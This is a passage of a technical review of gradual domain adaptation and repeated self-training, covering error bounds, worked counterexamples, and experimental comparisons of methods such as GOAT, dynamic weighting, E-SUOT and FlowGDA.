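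Let L be the teacher's loss before the shift and L* the lowest loss that any allowed classifier can reach after it. With unlimited unlabelled data,

student's loss ≤ 2/(1 − dR) · L + L*.

To see where this comes from, take R = 1, d = 0.5, L = 0.1% and L* = 0. Moving an example by 0.5 changes its score by at most 0.5. A pseudo-label can therefore be wrong only if the example scored at most 0.5 on the correct side before the shift, or was already on the wrong side. Every such example had a ramp loss of at least 0.5. Since the average loss was 0.1%, at most 0.2% of the pseudo-labels can be wrong.

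Some classifier fits the true labels with zero loss. On the pseudo-labels its loss is at most 0.2%, because a wrong label costs at most 1. The student has the lowest possible loss on the pseudo-labels, so its loss on them is at most 0.2% too. Switching back to the true labels can add another 0.2%, for a total of 0.4%, four times the initial loss. (The paper states its lemma on wrong pseudo-labels with an extra factor of 2. The lemma's own proof doesn't need it, and the theorem is correct only without it.)

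If the initial loss is zero and every domain has a classifier with zero loss, the student's loss stays at zero for any number of steps.

With n unlabelled examples per domain, the bound gains a term of (4BR + √(2 log(2/δ)))/√n, where B is the typical length of an input and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For B = R = 1 and δ = 5%, reducing this term to 0.1% takes about 45 million examples per domain.

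### Several shifts in a row

Applying the theorem repeatedly gives Corollary 3.3, which states that after T steps with unlimited data, the loss is at most β^(T+1) times the initial loss, where β = 2/(1 − dR). This assumes that for every domain, some classifier performs at least as well as the source classifier did on the source.

With β = 4 and an initial loss of 0.001, the bound is 6.4% after two steps and 25.6% after three. After four it exceeds 100% and is vacuous. The bound includes one more power of β than the number of steps, to cover the L* added at each step. If L* is zero throughout, the bound grows by exactly a factor of β per step and reaches each of these figures one step later.

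Even if the examples hardly move, β is at least 2, so after 20 steps the corollary's bound is about two million times the initial loss. Yet in the earlier test with 2,000 rotated digit images, 20 steps of regularised self-training ended at 93.1% accuracy. The corollary describes the worst case and is useless for predicting the accuracy of a run like that one.

### A sequence with exponential growth

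The error can grow exponentially in the worst case. Example 3.4 of Kumar and colleagues moves correctly classified examples across the decision boundary a few at a time, first stopping them just short of it so that no single step is too long. The positions printed in the paper don't quite work, so the version here uses different ones.

The data have one feature, x, the weight limit is 1, and the classifier's score is x. Half of all examples are negative and are at −10. Another 0.1% are positive examples at −0.9, which the classifier mislabels, and the remaining positive examples are at 1. In the first step, a group of positive examples half as large as the currently mislabeled set moves from 1 to 0.05, where the classifier still labels it correctly. In the second step, this group moves to −0.9, where the classifier mislabels it too. The next two steps repeat this with a larger group.

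The student never corrects these mistakes, although a boundary at −5 would be right in every domain. At the first step, keeping the boundary at 0 gives a loss of 0.1 on each existing mistake, because its pseudo-label is negative, and 0.95 on each example at 0.05. There are half as many of these examples as mistakes, so the total loss is 0.575 per mistake. Moving the boundary left to fit the examples at 0.05 would raise the total to 1 per mistake. The boundary therefore stays at 0, and the mistakes grow by half every two steps, from 0.1% to 0.76% after ten steps and 5.8% after 20.

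In the paper's version, the mistakes are at −0.1 and the stopover is at 0.5. Keeping the boundary then gives a loss of 1.15 per mistake and moving it still gives a loss of 1, so the student moves the boundary and corrects every mistake in the first step. If the mistakes are instead close enough to −1 and the stopover is close enough to 0, the error grows at the rate the paper states, roughly doubling every two steps.

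Kumar and colleagues call their analysis tight because of this example. The example shows that the loss can grow exponentially, but it grows much more slowly than the theorem allows. With steps of 0.95, the theorem allows the loss to grow 40-fold per step, while in the version above it grows by a factor of about 1.2.

### Why the loss needs a ceiling

The proof relies on the loss for each wrong pseudo-label being at most 1. The more common hinge loss is unbounded, because it keeps increasing as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary. In Example 3.7, a few wrong pseudo-labels are therefore enough to keep the classifier from changing.

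Suppose 99% of the examples are ordinary and 1% are outliers. The ordinary positive examples are at (1, 1), the positive outliers are at (−0.5, 99), and the negative examples mirror the positive ones. The source classifier uses only the first feature, so it mislabels the outliers. In the intermediate domain, the ordinary positive examples move to (1/3, 1), and in the target they move to (−1/3, 1).

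The student should switch to the second feature in the intermediate domain, where the ordinary examples still have correct pseudo-labels. But the outliers have incorrect pseudo-labels and lie 99 times as far out along that feature. Under the hinge loss, their effect exactly cancels that of the ordinary examples, so the classifier doesn't change and gets every target example wrong. Under the ramp loss, the student incurs a loss of 1 on each outlier but turns towards the second feature and labels every target example correctly.

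Kumar and colleagues note that, despite this example, the hinge loss usually works better in practice because it is much easier to minimise.

### Gaussian clusters

Stronger assumptions about the data can stop the growth. In Theorem 4.1, each class is a spherical Gaussian cluster, and the two centres lie on opposite sides of a fixed midpoint. Each step moves a centre by at most a quarter of its minimum distance from the midpoint. Unlabelled data is unlimited, and the starting classifier's direction is within about 14 degrees of the best one. Under these conditions, gradual self-training ends with exactly the best classifier for the target.

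A step can turn the best direction by at most about another 14 degrees, so the old classifier is within about 29 degrees of the new best one. Training the student minimizes the loss on its own predictions among classifiers near the old one. Kumar and colleagues prove that the new best direction is the only minimum in that neighbourhood.

The argument pairs each input with its mirror image across the line halfway between the best direction and another candidate direction. Switching from the candidate to the best direction lowers the loss on one input in the pair by exactly as much as it raises the loss on the other. The input whose loss falls is always the more common one, because it lies closer to a cluster centre, so the best direction has the lower average loss.

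Each step removes the previous classifier's error in direction, so this error does not accumulate. Accuracy can still fall if the clusters spread out or move closer together, because then even the best classifier makes more mistakes. The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimum near the old classifier, a question Kumar and colleagues leave to future work.

### Accuracy in experiments

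In 2020, Kumar and colleagues compared gradual self-training with three alternatives: the unadapted source model, a model self-trained directly on the target, and a model self-trained on all the unlabelled data pooled. The table shows target accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Artificial clusters | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model only | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
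| Direct self-training on the target | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on pooled data | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The pooled method is the most informative comparison, because it uses the same unlabelled images as the gradual method and differs only in ignoring their order. On the rotated digits, using the order raises accuracy by 50 percentage points. Each image appears at only one angle, so the gain can't come from following a single digit as it turns.

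The gain is much smaller on the portraits. Source accuracy was 98%, so gradual self-training recovers less than 9 of the roughly 23 points lost to the shift.

Later experiments in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) show a similar pattern at higher accuracy, using a somewhat larger network. With the standard optimiser Adam, gradual self-training raised target accuracy from 25.3% to 93.8% on rotated digits, from 86.4% to 93.3% on the portraits, and from 69.8% to 74.0% on predicting forest type from a table of map data. The gradual figures are slightly optimistic because each is the best target accuracy across several choices for the number of intermediate domains.

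*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared gradual self-training with three methods that adapt directly by matching the source and target distributions. With two intermediate domains, gradual self-training reached 61.6% accuracy on digits rotated by 45 degrees, against 51.6% for the best direct method. On the forest data, accuracy was about the same (66.9% against 67.0%), even though the direct methods had no access to the intermediate data.

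### A bound that grows linearly

Such results made the exponential bound look too pessimistic. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced it with one that adds an amount per step instead of multiplying. Up to constants and logarithms,

target loss ≤ source loss + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT).

Here Δ is the Wasserstein distance between consecutive domains, averaged over the steps. In its simplest version, this distance is how far examples have to move on average, whereas d above is the furthest any example has to move. TΔ is the total length of the path from source to target. The bound holds for any loss that doesn't change too steeply, and a later paper by He and colleagues gives the same result.

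In the proof, Lemma 1 shows that if examples move only a little on average, a fixed classifier's scores change only a little, and so does its average loss. For the ramp loss and the weight cap R, the loss changes by at most √(R² + 1) times the distance. Proposition 1 then shows that the student's loss on the new domain exceeds the teacher's loss on the old one by at most this amount plus a sampling error. Adding this up over T steps gives the terms TΔ and T/√n, and an argument from online learning gives the last term.

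We can compare the two bounds using the earlier numbers: R = 1, an initial loss of 0.001, unlimited data and a maximum movement of 0.5 per step. The linear bound also depends on how many examples move.

| Steps | Exponential bound | Linear bound, all examples move 0.5 | Linear bound, 1% of examples move 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 70.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6.4% | above 100% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 25.6% | above 100% | 2.2% |
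| 4 | above 100% | above 100% | 2.9% |
| 20 | above 100% | above 100% | 14.2% |

The linear bound is much better if few examples move at each step, but worse over the first few steps if all of them move.

This also explains how a linear bound can be consistent with the exponential example. The bound is linear in the path length, and it is linear in the number of steps only if the average step stays the same size. In the example, few data points move at first, but the number keeps growing. Each new mistake moves a total distance of 1.9, from 1 to −0.9, so the path length is 1.9 times the share of new mistakes and also grows exponentially. After 20 steps, the new mistakes make up 5.7% of the data and the path length is 0.11, for which Lemma 1 allows the loss to rise by up to 15 percentage points.

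### Does the linear bound show that adapting helps?

It does not, because the unadapted source classifier has a guarantee that is at least as good. Lemma 1 holds for any two distributions, so it can be applied once, directly from source to target:

source classifier's target loss ≤ its source loss + √(R² + 1) · (distance from source to target).

The direct distance from source to target can't be longer than a path through intermediate domains, as He and colleagues note in their Proposition 2. The source classifier also avoids the sampling error that pseudo-labelling adds at each step. These bounds alone therefore give no reason to adapt the classifier.

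The proof of Proposition 1 assumes that the student reproduces the teacher's output on every training example, which makes sense if the pseudo-labels are the teacher's raw scores. But with unlimited data, such a student is a copy of the teacher. The proof therefore doesn't account for any errors that self-training might correct, and the bound describes how fast the error of an essentially unchanged classifier can grow as the distribution shifts.

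The assumption fails with hard labels, and the linear bound can then fail too. In the one-feature example from the discussion of training without a shift, one round of hard-label self-training raised the ramp loss from about 0.10 to 0.19. The distribution didn't change and the data were unlimited, so the bound would have allowed no increase. Wang and colleagues describe hard labels as a small modification to the loss function, but this modification lets the student move away from the teacher, which can lower or raise the error. I don't think their bound is a guarantee for the algorithm that Kumar and colleagues analysed.

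The exponential bound does distinguish the two methods in some cases. When the tight clusters rotate by 120 degrees in four steps, each example moves about 0.52 per step, which is within the margin of 1. The initial loss is zero, so Corollary 3.3 guarantees zero loss on the target, while the unadapted classifier gets every target example wrong. The linear bound exceeds 100% at the second step.

### When the error stays bounded

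Accumulated error is still a concern in recent work. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025), for example, relies on small shifts between stages to keep mistakes from building up.

Schapiro and Zhao tried to prove a tighter bound than the linear one for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. In their experiments, this method was about 0.8 percentage points more accurate than Adam on average. However, their bound is no better than the earlier one in the limit of infinite data, and it is looser for finite data. They note that the analysis applies uniformly to every classifier in the model class, and conjecture that a tighter bound would have to use properties of the particular classifier that training finds. The comparison with the source classifier supports this,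 since a bound that holds for every classifier can hardly show an advantage for the adapted one.

In *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2024) change the algorithm instead. Their student minimises its worst error over all distributions that are within a certain distance of the pseudo-labelled data and belong to the same known family as the true distributions, such as pairs of Gaussian clusters.

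Let g(D) be an upper bound on the lowest worst-case error that any classifier can achieve over distributions within distance D of a given distribution. If the current error is E and the next shift has size D, the next error is at most g(2λE + D), where λ is the distance assigned to changing a label. The distance 2λE + D accounts for both the wrong pseudo-labels and the new shift.

The growth of the error depends on how steeply g rises. An error of E now contributes at most 2λE times the slope of g to the next error. If 2λ times the slope is above 1, the bound on the error grows exponentially. If the slope is at most 1/(3λ), this multiplier is at most two thirds, so the effect of each old error shrinks at every step. When each step adds at most 1%, for instance, the error never exceeds 3%, no matter how many steps there are. If g is zero for small distances, as it can be when there is a clear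 gap between the classes, small enough steps add no error.

For Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ, whose centres stay at least M from the midpoint, the error is guaranteed to be at most e^(−M²/(18σ²)) after any number of steps of size up to M/3. Without the Gaussian assumption, the error bound again grows exponentially with the number of steps. The method therefore needs the right family of distributions to be specified in advance, and ordinary self-training doesn't use that information.

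Saberi and colleagues are generous in describing the guaranteed error as close to the best possible. With M = 6σ, the guaranteed error is 13.5%, while the best classifier would misclassify about one in a billion examples.

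## Which intermediate domains help, and how many?

Gradual self-training needs each domain to be close to the one before it. Closeness depends on the measure of distance, and a sequence can be gradual by one measure yet give almost no benefit.

### Mixing is not the same as moving

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues tested gradual self-training on rotated digits, using intermediate sets that contained no intermediate angles. The source images were rotated 0 to 5 degrees and the target images 55 to 60 degrees. Each intermediate set mixed source-like and target-like images, starting at 95% and 5%, then 90% and 10%, and so on for 20 steps. Gradual self-training on these sets reached 33.5% accuracy on the target, compared with 33.0% for direct adaptation. With real intermediate angles, it reached 87.9%.

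The mixed sets don't help because the first step already requires the classifier to label images turned by more than 50 degrees, and the source classifier gets only about 32% of those right. Later sets contain more of these images but nothing that links them to the upright ones.

Total variation, the share of examples you would have to swap to turn one distribution into the other, is only 5% per step here. Wasserstein distances instead measure how far examples have to move. To compare the two kinds of path, suppose every image has to move a distance of 1 in a straight line over 20 steps.

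| Size of one step | Every image moves a little | A few images move all the way |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 0.05 |
| Average distance moved | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Root-mean-square distance moved | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Largest distance moved (Wasserstein-infinity) | 0.05 | 1 |

Total variation ranks the two paths in the wrong order, while Wasserstein-infinity, which the exponential bound uses, ranks them correctly. The average Wasserstein distance doesn't distinguish them. This is a problem for the linear bound of Wang and colleagues, which allows several Wasserstein distances but is tightest with the average one. With that distance, both paths have the same number of steps and the same total length, so the bound is the same for the path that works and the one that fails.

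### The shortest path and its spacing

The main term in the linear bound is the path length TΔ, where T is the number of steps and Δ is the average Wasserstein distance per step. The bound is therefore lowest when the intermediate domains lie on a shortest path from source to target (a Wasserstein geodesic). To construct one, we pair source and target examples by optimal transport, then move each source example in a straight line towards its partner. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) likewise notes that a chain of domains gets longer in total when it deviates from the best path.

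He and colleagues recommend spacing the domains evenly along this path. However, TΔ depends only on the total length, so it is the same for two steps of 0.5 as for one of 0.2 and one of 0.8. The argument for even spacing comes from the older exponential bound, in which a step of size d can multiply the loss by 2/(1 − dR), where R caps the length of the weights. With R = 1 and a perfect classifier available in every domain, two steps of 0.5 multiply the loss by at most 4 × 4 = 16, while steps of 0.2 and 0.8 allow 2.5 × 10 = 25, because the larger step raises the bound more than the smaller one lowers it.

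A short path also isn't enough if the distance is measured in the wrong space. In pixel space, the midpoint of the straight line between an upright digit and a rotated one is an image of two faint digits on top of each other. Rotating the digit follows a longer, curved path through pixel space, but every image on it is a normal digit.

### Is there an optimal number of steps?

More steps make each shift smaller, but each round of pseudo-labelling can add errors. He and colleagues argue that their bound captures this trade-off and implies an optimal number of steps. With n unlabelled examples per domain and a fixed path length, the terms that depend on T are

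T/√n + 1/√(nT).

The first term is the sampling error that builds up over the steps, and the second falls as the total amount of data grows. If all the constants are 1, the sum is smallest at T = 0.63, whatever n is. With 2,000 examples per domain, it is 4.5% for one step, 6.1% for two and 23% for ten. The paper's own formula, which also charges for the length of each step, is

T = (1/(2(1 + Δ√n)))^(2/3),

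and this is never above 0.63 either. Taken at face value, the bound therefore recommends adapting directly to the target.

The factors that this short version leaves out can move the optimum above one step. For a three-layer network, the full theorem has a term √((log nT)⁷/(nT)), which is very large at first and shrinks as steps are added. With n = 2,000, a 5% chance of failure and the remaining constants still set to 1, the minimum moves to about 52 steps. But the bound there is about 19, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

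The other source of an optimum is a limit on step size. He and colleagues take the optimal number of steps to be the larger of two numbers: the value from the formula above, and the source-to-target distance divided by the largest allowed average step. Since the formula gives less than one step, the second number is larger whenever the distance exceeds one allowed step. The best choice is then the fewest steps the limit permits, but the linear bound doesn't determine the limit.

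The exponential bound does limit the number of steps, because it requires every step to be shorter than the margin 1/R. Suppose R = 1, every example has to move a total distance of 2, and some classifier is perfect in every domain. Two equal steps would each have length 1, which is too long for the theorem. Three equal steps multiply the loss by at most 216, four by 256 and ten by about 9,500. The bound is far too pessimistic for choosing T in practice, but it does show a trade-off between the number of steps and their length, and it is smallest at T = 3.

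Experiments also show a trade-off. Wang and colleagues varied T on rotated digits, colour-shifted digits, the yearbook portraits and the forest data, with three sample sizes for each. As T increased, target error first fell and then rose. Each additional domain added n examples, so the early fall may come partly from having more data. The later rise happened despite the extra data, so it is better evidence that errors accumulate.

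### GOAT

Real data rarely come with enough intermediate domains, so He and colleagues generate more. Their method, GOAT, has four steps:

1. **Embed the data.** The first two layers of a convolutional network turn each image into a list of features. The researchers train these layers by self-training on the real domains, then freeze them.
2. **Compute a transport plan.** The plan pairs source and target features so as to minimise the total cost of moving one set onto the other. One example can be split between several partners.
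3. **Interpolate.** For a pair with source features z and target features z′, the example in generated domain t is (1 − t/T)·z + (t/T)·z′.
4. **Self-train along the path.** The source classifier labels the first generated domain, the student labels the next, and so on to the target.

If some real intermediate domains exist, GOAT generates new ones between each neighbouring pair. Computing an exact transport plan for this is slow on large datasets, because the time grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of examples. With an approximate plan, the time grows roughly as the square.

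The table compares plain gradual self-training on the real domains with GOAT, which adds four generated domains between each pair. The digits rotate by 45 degrees in this experiment.

| Real intermediate domains | Rotated digits | Colour-shifted digits | Portraits | Forest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.3% → 47.5% | 40.5% → 79.1% | 73.3% → 74.2% | 63.0% → 66.5% |
| 1 | 56.3% → 56.2% | 54.2% → 85.3% | 74.5% → 74.7% | 65.9% → 69.1% |
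| 2 | 61.6% → 70.3% | 67.6% → 90.3% | 77.0% → 77.2% | 66.9% → 69.8% |
| 4 | 75.5% → 82.7% | 77.4% → 91.3% | 82.0% → 81.8% | 67.7% → 69.4% |

GOAT helps most on the colour-shifted digits, where the shift adds the same amount to every pixel, so all the images move along parallel straight lines. This is the kind of path GOAT assumes. On the rotated digits, it helps only once there are at least two real domains. When the real domains are closer together, a straight line better approximates the rotation between them.

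On the portraits with two real domains, adding three generated domains per gap raises accuracy from 77.0% to 79.9%, but adding four raises it only to 77.2%. To choose the number of generated domains without target labels, He and colleagues suggest using the most confident pseudo-labels on the target as a validation set. This can fail if the classifier is confident in wrong labels.

They also used rotated digits with two real domains to test which parts of the method matter. Interpolating features from the second layer worked much better than interpolating raw pixels, and better than interpolating features from deeper layers. Random or uniform pairings gave no real improvement over plain gradual self-training, so blending images alone is not enough. The optimal plan did nearly as well as the true pairing, which links each image to its own rotated copy. This test is easier than most real problems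 because the target contains exactly the same digits as the source, whereas no one in the source portraits has a counterpart in the target.

### When transport pairs different classes

The transport plan uses distances between features and ignores labels, so it can pair a source example with a target example from another class. When the two clusters rotate anticlockwise by 120 degrees on a circle of radius 1, the positive source cluster is 1.73 away from the positive target cluster but only 1 away from the negative one. The plan that minimizes distance therefore pairs every example with the wrong class.

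GOAT then generates a smooth path that moves the positive cluster 60 degrees clockwise onto the negative target cluster. Each step is small enough for self-training to follow, but the final classifier gets every target example wrong. It is also fully confident, so the validation check on confident pseudo-labels would not detect the problem. Adding one real domain at 60 degrees fixes the pairing, because each cluster is then closest to its own class at both stages.

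He et al. assume that the features determine the label in the same way in every domain, and argue that the distance between labelled distributions then reduces to the distance between unlabelled ones. The rotating clusters are a counterexample. No input occurs in both domains, so they satisfy the assumption, but the unlabelled distance is 1, while the distance is 1.73 if every example must keep its label.

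A change in the class mix also forces wrong pairs, even with perfect features. If half of the source examples are dogs and half are cats, while 80% of the target examples are dogs, the plan has to pair cats making up at least 30% of the source data with target dogs. The examples generated between them have features partway from cat to dog, and the classifier has to label each one. If it labels them as cats all the way along the path, it learns to mislabel some of the target dogs.

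### Dynamic weighting

The method in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (October 2025) changes the loss instead of generating examples. It trains on two neighbouring domains at once and shifts the weight from the current domain to the next in equal steps. It also refreshes the pseudo-labels batch by batch, so later batches get labels from the updated model.

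A weighted average of the losses on two domains equals the loss on a mixture of them, which is the kind of path that failed in Kumar and colleagues' test. Yet the weighting method reached 83.6% accuracy on digits rotated by 45 degrees, with four weighting steps and no real intermediate domains. The weighting added only about two points, since accuracy was already 81.5% without any intermediate weights. The smaller rotation and the other training choices probably matter more.

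A single real intermediate domain helped much more, raising accuracy from 81.5% to 95.9% without intermediate weights. Adding four weighting steps raised it to 96.8%. On the portraits, where the shift is less regular, one real domain raised accuracy only from 83.7% to 84.1%.

In a separate comparison of weighting schedules on the rotated digits, equal steps reached 88.1%, random weights 86.1%, and a constant weight of one half 84.1%. It is unclear why the figure for equal steps is 4.5 points higher than the one in the main results, which also used four steps and no intermediate domains.

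### Flow-based methods

Flow-based methods move examples from the source towards the target in many small steps. In one common version, the direction depends on how quickly the density of target examples rises around each point. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* that estimating this density from a sample is unreliable. A bad estimate can push examples into regions that contain few real target examples.

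Their method, E-SUOT (February 2026), avoids estimating the density. Each step looks for a new distribution that is closer to the target but still close to the current one in Wasserstein distance. This problem has an equivalent form, called the semi-dual, in which a network learns to score how desirable each location is, using only samples from the two distributions. A second network then learns to move each example to a location with a high score, with a penalty for moving far. The basic version trains the two networks against each other, which is unstable, so the researchers add an entropy term that lets them train one network after the other.

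They compared several methods on the same precomputed features. GGF is an earlier flow-based method that estimates the target density.

| Method | Portraits | Digits rotated 45° | Digits rotated 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model only | 71.2% | 58.4% | 36.8% |
| Self-training on the target | 77.4% | 58.7% | 39.9% |
| GOAT | 74.9% | 65.0% | 37.2% |
| GGF | 83.4% | 57.7% | 40.8% |
| Dynamic weighting | 84.3% | 60.3% | 43.9% |
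| E-SUOT | 86.4% | 72.1% | 51.0% |

E-SUOT has the highest accuracy on all three tasks, but the result depends heavily on how it measures closeness to the target. Replacing the KL divergence with any of three other measures lowered accuracy on the 45-degree digits from 72.1% to about 60%, barely above the source model. A user without target labels could not easily tell which measure was right. On Office-Home, whose domains are styles of object image, E-SUOT averaged 73.5%, compared with 73.1% for the method that supplied its features.

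E-SUOT uses unbalanced transport, which doesn't have to match the two distributions exactly, so it can reduce the forced pairing of cats with dogs. But it still aligns features without checking classes. It assumes that an example keeps its label as it moves, so moving a dog into a region of cats would train the classifier on the wrong label there. Chen and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and note that the method doesn't explicitly use pseudo-labels.

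*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) adds a check that features keep their class as they move between domains. Its method, FlowGDA, learns how features move between each pair of neighbouring domains by regression on straight lines between their features. A second flow moves labelled source features towards the current domain, and a frozen copy of the source classifier must still give them their original labels. The check matters because the training loss pairs examples by their position in a batch, which does not keep classes together.

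FlowGDA reached 97.0% on rotated digits, 99.2% on colour-shifted digits, 87.6% on the portraits and 76.1% on the forest data. The paper's comparison omits dynamic weighting, whose published figures on the same datasets are 97.6%, 98.3%, 87.1% and 74.2%. The two methods are within a percentage point of each other on three of the four datasets. Both sets of results rely on real intermediate domains in a known order.

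Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the dataset has the same name. Without intermediate domains, dynamic weighting scores above 80% on 45-degree digits in its own paper but 60.3% in the E-SUOT comparison, which uses different features. The FlowGDA and dynamic-weighting papers both list plain gradual self-training at 83.8% on rotated digits and GOAT at 86.4%. However, the 83.8% matches Kumar and colleagues' result for a 60-degree rotation, while the 86.4% is GOAT's best result for 45 degrees with four real domains. In He and colleagues' own experiment, plain gradual self-training reached 75.5% with those four domains, so GOAT's advantage was about 11 points rather than the roughly 3 points between the listed scores.

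### Without natural intermediate data

Generated domains cannot determine which target group belongs to which class if the source and target data do not, as with the rotating clusters. A generator adds an assumption about how examples moved, usually that they took a short path in some feature space.

That assumption can be very useful when it is true. GOAT almost doubled accuracy on the colour-shifted digits without any real intermediate domains. When the assumption is only roughly true, the gains are smaller and less reliable. At 60 degrees, E-SUOT improved on the source model by 14 points but still misclassified about half of the digits. Kumar and colleagues' much simpler procedure reached 87.9% accuracy with real images from the angles in between.

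Even a few unlabelled examples from partway through the shift can therefore help more than a better generator, as long as they reflect how the data actually changed. Even a large collection would repeat the mixing experiment if it contained only old and new examples.

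## What happens when self-training is repeated many times?

Small gains and losses in self-training can build up over many rounds, even when the unlabelled data always come from the same distribution. Most of the exact results in this setting are for linear models.

### From one round's accuracy to the next

In *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, Oymak and Gulcu (2020) reduce repeated self-training to repeated use of one formula. Their data form two equally common Gaussian clusters, centred on opposite sides of the origin at a distance of 1 from it, with noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. Each round draws a fresh batch of unlabelled inputs, multiplies each input by its hard pseudo-label, and averages the results to get the student's weights.

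The accuracy of a classifier here depends only on the angle between its weights and the line through the cluster centres. If α is the cosine of that angle, accuracy is Φ(α/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With many features, the student's angle follows from the teacher's:

cot(student's angle) = (1 − 2e + σαΛ) / (σ√((1 − α²)Λ² + 1/u)).

Here e is the share of wrong pseudo-labels, Λ is twice the standard normal density at α/σ, and u is the batch size divided by the number of features. A larger cotangent means a more accurate student. The numerator measures how strongly the student's weights point in the right direction. In the denominator, the Λ² term comes from the error in the teacher's direction, part of which passes to the student through the pseudo-labels. The 1/u term comes from sampling noise in the new batch.

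One of the paper's examples has 400 features, 20 labelled examples and σ = 0.75. The first classifier is then 65% accurate, and the best possible one is 91% accurate. The formula gives these accuracies:

| Unlabelled examples per round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65% | 63% | 62% | 61% | 50% |
| 400 | 65% | 72% | 79% | 83% | 85% |

Repeating self-training makes the classifier worse when each round has fewer than about 110 examples, because each new batch then adds more noise than the averaging removes. The accuracy limit of 85% is close to the 86% that 400 true labels would give. Each student is trained from scratch, so it can learn only from a single batch.

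Reusing the same batch is less effective than using a fresh one each round. In Oymak and Gulcu's simulations, three rounds with fresh batches did noticeably better than 20 rounds on one batch, which got stuck at a worse classifier.

### When does rejecting unsure examples help?

The same formula applies to a student that rejects examples close to the teacher's boundary. In the example above, rejecting examples within 0.5 of the boundary discards 47% of the first batch and reduces the share of wrong labels from 35% to 28%. The break-even batch size falls from about 110 to 89. With 400 examples per round, rejection raises accuracy after the first round from 72.3% to 73.3%. With unlimited data, it would lower accuracy from 80.7% to 80.5%. This agrees with the paper's observation that rejection helps more when unlabelled data are scarce.

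Rejection doesn't help if the classes have no gap between them. Oymak and Gulcu prove this for classes that together form a single Gaussian cloud, where an unregularised student trained with squared loss on unlimited data keeps the teacher's boundary whatever the threshold. One gradient step, instead of training to the end, multiplies the cotangent by 1 + 1/σ², because the step pulls the weights towards the direction in which the data vary most, which in this model separates the classes. If a spurious feature varied more, the same step would favour that feature, as in Garg and colleagues' failure case.

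### Many small updates

A student can avoid the 85% ceiling by staying close to its teacher, which lets it keep what was learned from earlier batches. Takahashi (2026), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, analyses this for two Gaussian clusters, with a fresh batch in each round and a penalty λ on the squared size of the weights. The analysis uses the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is not fully rigorous, but the results closely match simulations.

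The best settings depend on how many rounds are available. If there are only a few, the student should change a lot in each round, using confident, nearly hard labels. If there are many, it should use soft labels and a very small penalty λ, so that each round moves the classifier only slightly. The movement is small because soft labels would leave the classifier unchanged if λ were zero and the batch were large enough.

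Small steps work well because each round improves the direction in proportion to λ, while the batch adds variance in proportion to λ². With λ = 0.01, a hundred rounds produce a total improvement of order 1 but add variance of order only 0.01.

For squared loss, Takahashi finds the whole path. Let M be the squared cosine between the weights and the line through the cluster centres, and M₀ its starting value. After a training time t, measured as λ times the number of rounds,

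M = 1/(1 + (1/M₀ − 1)·exp(−t/t₀)),

where t₀ depends on the noise, the class mix and the batch size. Starting from M₀ = 0.1, M reaches 0.45 at t = 2t₀ and 0.94 at t = 5t₀. Any informative start therefore leads to the right direction eventually, but only if each batch contains more examples than there are features.

With balanced classes, many rounds of this procedure perform almost as well as supervised learning with true labels on the same amount of data. Takahashi also finds that rejecting low-confidence examples helps mostly when there are few rounds, and in that case helps more with large batches than with small ones. Oymak and Gulcu report the opposite effect of batch size, possibly because the two analyses use different classifiers and tune different settings.

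### Unequal classes

If one class is much more common than the other, the direction of the boundary still improves, but its position can end up wrong. The penalty shrinks the weights a little in every round but not the constant offset. Under squared loss, the weights go to zero while the offset settles at a fixed value, so the offset determines every prediction and the classifier puts all inputs in one class. With a 20/80 mix, always predicting the larger class gives an error of 20%, however well the weights line up with the clusters.

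The best penalty is therefore so small that training effectively stops before the direction is fully learned. Takahashi proposes making the soft labels gradually harder, which counteracts the shrinking, and keeping the offset at its value from supervised training. Together, these changes bring the error close to that of supervised learning, even with a 20/80 mix.

The numerical tests have no distribution shift. Fixing the offset assumes its source value is still right for the target, which would be risky if the class mix changed.

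### Forgetting the signal

Wu and colleagues study a regression setting in which a student with more weights than examples can lose signal as well as noise, and they analyze the balance between these two losses over many rounds. Only the first model's labels contain noise. Here τ is the number of features per example minus 1, so τ = 1 means twice as many features as examples.

Suppose first that all features vary equally, the true weights have squared length r² and the label noise has variance v. Every round then multiplies each part of the weights by 1/(1 + τ) on average, whether it is signal or noise. The recursion in the paper's main theorem simplifies to

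error after t rounds = r² + (v/τ − r²/(1 + τ)) / (1 + τ)^t.

The error falls in every round if the bracket is positive and rises in every round if it is negative, so repetition helps only if r²/v < (1 + τ)/τ. The appendix prints this threshold as τ(1 + τ), which agrees with the theorem only at τ = 1. The error's limit, r², is the error of a model that always outputs zero, so repetition helps in this case only when the first model is worse than such a model.

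The outlook is better if the signal lies in a direction where the inputs vary more. Let s be the variance in that direction, with a variance of 1 in all others. A round now keeps a share s/(s + τ) of the signal but still only 1/(1 + τ) of the noise error. For s = 25, τ = 1 and r² = v = 1, the theorem gives:

| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
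| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
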